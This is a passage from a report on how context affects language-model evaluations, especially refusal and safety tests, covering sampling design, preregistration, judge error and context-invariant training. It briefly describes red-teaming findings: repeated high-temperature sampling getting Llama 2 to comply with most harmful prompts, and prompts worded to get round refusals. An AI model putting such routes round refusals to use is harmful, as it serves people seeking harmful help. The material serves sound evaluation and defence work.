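A shared context creates this correlation because it raises or lowers the scores on many items together. With 500 items and v = 0.16, a correlation of only 0.015 increases the standard error from 1.8 points to 5.2. When every item has its own settings, those that raise the score on one item tend to be offset by those that lower it on another.

On Hellaswag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the reported correlation between items fell from 0.457 to 0.119. These values are too large to use in the formula. For a 100-item test, 0.457 would imply a standard deviation between runs of about 31 points, but the observed figure was closer to 5, so the direct measurements of spread are better evidence. Reducing the standard deviation of the average score to 2 points took about 6.5 runs when only one setting varied between runs, and about 3 with instance-level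 randomisation. Some of that reduction in runs came from varying several settings at once, which lowered the spread even when all items in a run shared the same settings. The experiments didn't include padding or safety tests.

Randomising by item can't make up for a small pool of contexts. If 500 items share ten passages, the evaluator still has a sample of only ten passages. Randomising by item also makes bad contexts hard to find if each context appears with only one or two items. A compromise is to pair each context with about 20 items, which is enough to identify suspicious contexts to recheck.

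### Finding realistic contexts

Deployment logs are the most direct source of realistic contexts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations uniformly after removing identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They used a judge model to measure how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, then compared these forecasts with the rates in real traffic after release.

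When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it selects because earlier models misbehaved on them. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. One forecast was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, against an actual 35.2), apparently because the test software didn't reproduce the real product closely enough.

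Contexts from logs also look less like tests. A classifier labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99% to 100% of the traditional tests.

Logs record how people used an earlier model, so they may miss new uses. For a refusal test, the evaluator also has to insert harmful requests into conversations where nobody made them. The resulting refusal rate applies only when such a request arrives and doesn't measure how often that happens.

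Evaluators outside the large companies rarely have access to logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about 3 on average. In the six categories most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they would be poor contexts for testing a coding agent.

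### Held-out and shared contexts

Developers can tune a model to any context they know about, deliberately or not. Evaluators should keep some contexts private until they run the evaluation, and replace them once developers have seen them. They can still publish the source, the sampling method and a few examples. When they replace contexts, they should run an old model on both sets to measure how much the change shifts scores, as NAEP did with students in its bridge study.

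Every model in a comparison should get the same pairings of item and context. Suppose model A is truly d points better than model B, and context adds errors to their scores with standard deviations σA and σB and a correlation of r. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the test puts B ahead is

Φ(−d / √(σA² + σB² − 2r × σA × σB))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A is 2 points better and each standard deviation is 3 points, separate contexts (r = 0) reverse the ranking 32% of the time. Shared contexts that affect the models similarly (r = 0.8) reverse it 15% of the time.

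The same context often affects models differently. Li and colleagues found low correlations between models across different sets of worked examples, and a clearly negative one between Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B. When the correlation is negative, testing both models in one shared context makes a reversal of their ranking more likely. Evaluators therefore need many shared contexts to make the error in each model's score small.

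### Decisions to fix before the run

An evaluator who tries several contexts, judges and exclusion rules can find a combination that supports almost any conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

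Vaccaro recommends registering a plan publicly before collecting data. The plan should contain the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the judge's version and instructions, and the rules for handling refusals and unusable replies. It should disclose how many prompts and models the researchers tried in the pilot, and separate the analyses that test a hypothesis from those that explore the data. An evaluator with private contexts can register a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.

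In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the plan before the tested model exists, so that nobody can tune the test to it. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, in two tasks where the true effect was zero. About 73% of the configurations that produced a false effect in one model did not produce one in the next.

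In one task, comparing food diaries, chance could explain much of the disappearance of false effects with the next model. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if at least 53 of 100 answers favoured the desired conclusion, and a fair coin would reach that threshold 31% of the time. About 69% of lucky results would therefore disappear anyway, close to the 72.7% observed. The protocol is still useful because it catches lucky results, but this task provides little evidence on whether contexts tuned to one model would work on another.

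### Searching for bad contexts

A random sample will probably miss rare but dangerous contexts, so an evaluator may also search for them. The results describe what an attacker or an unlucky user could encounter, and the evaluator must not include them in the average.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, explains how much repeated attempts can raise the chance of a success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%. In one case the chapter cites, researchers sampled 50 replies to each harmful prompt at a high temperature, with no special attack. Llama 2 7B Chat complied at least once with 83% of the prompts.

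Testing many contexts and reporting the worst result tends to make the model look worse in that context than it is, because the result is partly bad luck. The evaluator should rerun the worst context and report how many contexts were tried.

An evaluator can deliberately oversample risky contexts and correct for it when averaging the results. Suppose 5% of help-desk conversations mention a disputed payment, but the evaluator draws half the sample from them. Weighting the average result for these conversations at 5%, and the average for the others at 95%, gives a valid overall average. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample.

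### A refusal evaluation from pilot to report

Suppose a bank is choosing between models A and B for its help desk. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluation tests the claim that the model refuses at least 90% of requests for help with fraud in help-desk conversations of up to an hour. The evaluator writes 200 such requests, each with a matched benign request, and randomly selects 300 past conversations with customers who agreed to this use. Two people check each pairing of a request with a conversation and replace any in which the conversation changes the right response. The report will state how many they replaced, because the replacements narrow the range of cases the result covers.

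In the pilot, the evaluator runs 40 pairs of requests in eight of the conversations, twice each, and finds an unclear grading rule, which they fix. The pilot also gives rough estimates of the variance components for harmful requests: 0.015 for items, 0.001 for contexts, 0.008 for item-by-context and 0.05 for the residual. The evaluator puts these into the variance formula to get the expected standard error for four designs of 2,000 calls each.

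| Design for 200 harmful requests | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One context, ten runs | 3.4 points |
| The same ten contexts for every request | 1.4 points |
| 100 contexts, ten for each request | 1.1 points |
| 2,000 contexts, a new one for every call | 1.0 points |

The evaluator chooses 100 contexts, because using 2,000 would barely reduce the error and would make bad contexts harder to find. Each context is paired with 20 requests. The evaluator holds another 50 conversations in reserve and keeps the remaining 142 private for the next version of the model.

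| Part | Calls per model |
|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,280 |
| Fixed core: 200 pairs with only the bank's system prompt, ten runs | 4,000 |
| Sampled part: 200 pairs, ten contexts each, one run | 4,000 |
| Recheck of the lowest-scoring contexts | 1,200 |
| Targeted search | 1,000 |
| Total | 11,480 |

Before the main run, the evaluator registers the plan and a stopping rule. Both models complete every planned call, whatever the early results show. If either model's standard error in the sampled part is then above 1.5 points, the evaluator runs both models on the 50 reserve contexts and then stops. This rule depends on precision rather than on which model is ahead, so the evaluator can't stop when the results favour one of them. Calls that still fail after two retries count as errors, not refusals.

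For the recheck, the evaluator runs all 200 harmful requests in each model's five lowest-scoring contexts, then runs them again in the lowest of the five and reports only that last result. For the targeted search, the evaluator tries ten requests in each of 80 specially written contexts, then runs all 200 in the worst one.

A judge model grades the replies without seeing the earlier conversation. To measure its errors in the sampled part, people check every reply to a harmful request that it flagged as compliant, and 500 per model that it didn't flag. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the relationship

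measured compliance = caught × true compliance + false alarms × (1 − true compliance)

where "caught" is the share of compliant replies that the judge flags, and "false alarms" is the share of refusals that it flags. Solving this for true compliance gives the corrected rates for harmful requests in the results table.

| Result (invented) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, fixed core | 95.5% | 92.4% |
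| Harmful requests refused, sampled contexts (95% interval) | 91.6% (89–94%) | 91.6% (89–94%) |
| Average shift | −3.9 points | −0.8 points |
| Per-item instability (INS), minus the noise floor | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Benign requests refused, core | 3% | 4% |
| Benign requests refused, sampled contexts | 4% | 9% |
| Harmful requests refused, lowest of the 100 contexts on rerun | 81% | 86% |
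| Harmful requests refused, worst context from the search (80 tried) | 62% | 79% |
| Compliant replies the judge caught | 90% | 80% |
| Refusals the judge flagged by mistake | 1% | 1% |

If the bank had used only the fixed core, it would have concluded that A refuses well over 90% of harmful requests and is better than B. Across real conversations, neither model clearly meets the 90% requirement, and the two refuse equally often. Before the correction for judge error, B appeared to lead by 92.4% to 91.5%, but only because the judge missed more of B's compliant replies.

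B's small average shift could also hide a weaker response to fraud, because B may have become more likely to refuse any request. Its refusals of benign requests rose by 5 points in the sampled contexts. If the bank wants a narrower interval, it should write more requests, because variation between requests now accounts for about two-thirds of the sampling variance.

### What to report

A reader needs six things to judge the result:

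- The exact context, including the system prompt, earlier messages, documents, order and length, with the model version and settings. For private contexts, the report can give a description, some examples and the registered hash.
- The universe of contexts claimed, where the sample came from, and what the evaluator excluded.
- The average shift between the standard context and the sampled ones, with an interval that includes the variation between contexts.
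- Per-item instability and its noise floor.
- The worst context in the random sample, rerun with fresh calls, and separately the worst one from any targeted search, with the number tried.
- The judge's error rates for each model, and for short and long contexts if the judge sees the whole conversation.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant text

Developers could try to remove the problem by training models to behave the same way in every context. If that worked, an evaluation would need only one context.

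In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts that express the same intent in different forms. Some, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers that a program can check. Others are open-ended, often worded to get round refusals, and need a judge, which is less reliable than a program.

A simple approach is to penalise any difference in performance between the two kinds of prompt. But training can then reduce the penalty by making the model worse on the checkable prompts. Wang and colleagues instead used

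penalty = (loss on open-ended prompts − loss on checkable prompts)²

and treated the second loss as a constant when updating the model, so the penalty itself can't push performance on the checkable prompts down.

One study measured both the share of prompts a model handled safely and the share of prompt groups in which it handled every version safely. On safety prompts that came from different models and methods than the training prompts, GPT-5.2 scored 85% by prompt but only 26% by group. For Qwen-2.5-14B, adding the study's penalty to a standard training method raised the group score from 14% to 61%, while adding a simple symmetric penalty instead lowered it to 9%.

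This is a large improvement, but the trained model still failed at least one version in 39% of the groups. The prompts varied in format and persuasive wording, so the results don't show how the model would handle 10,000 tokens of unrelated text. A very strong penalty also reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because it suppresses legitimate differences between prompts.

Other training methods have helped less with unfamiliar tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst prompt wording remained 40% to 57% of performance. Two methods that penalized inconsistency mostly did no better than training on varied wordings. One of them made Llama models' answers more consistent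 on familiar tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones.

Some methods reduce a model's sensitivity to prompt format without retraining. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on 52 tasks while varying spacing, punctuation and labels. The best was batch calibration, which subtracts a model's average preference for each answer across a batch of questions. It significantly reduced the gap between formats in six of eight models, whereas fine-tuning on varied formats did so in only one. However, batch calibration assumes that the answers are fairly balanced, and its performance dropped most when 90% of the correct answers were the same. Safety data are often similarly unbalanced because most replies are harmless.

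Larger models' scores varied less across formats. Across ten tasks, the average gap between the best and worst format was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, though it reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced these average gaps to 1.8 and 2.8 points.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that sensitivity to prompt templates may come more from evaluation methods than from the models. Evaluators should therefore check their scoring before adding more contexts. But scoring can't explain all the effects of padding, because padding also changed the models' reasoning and calculations in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's study.

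Even if training succeeded, evaluators would still need to test several contexts, because results from just one couldn't show that the training had worked. The test would also have to include contexts the developer didn't use in training, and edits to the context that should change the answer, to catch a model that has learned to ignore everything before the final request.
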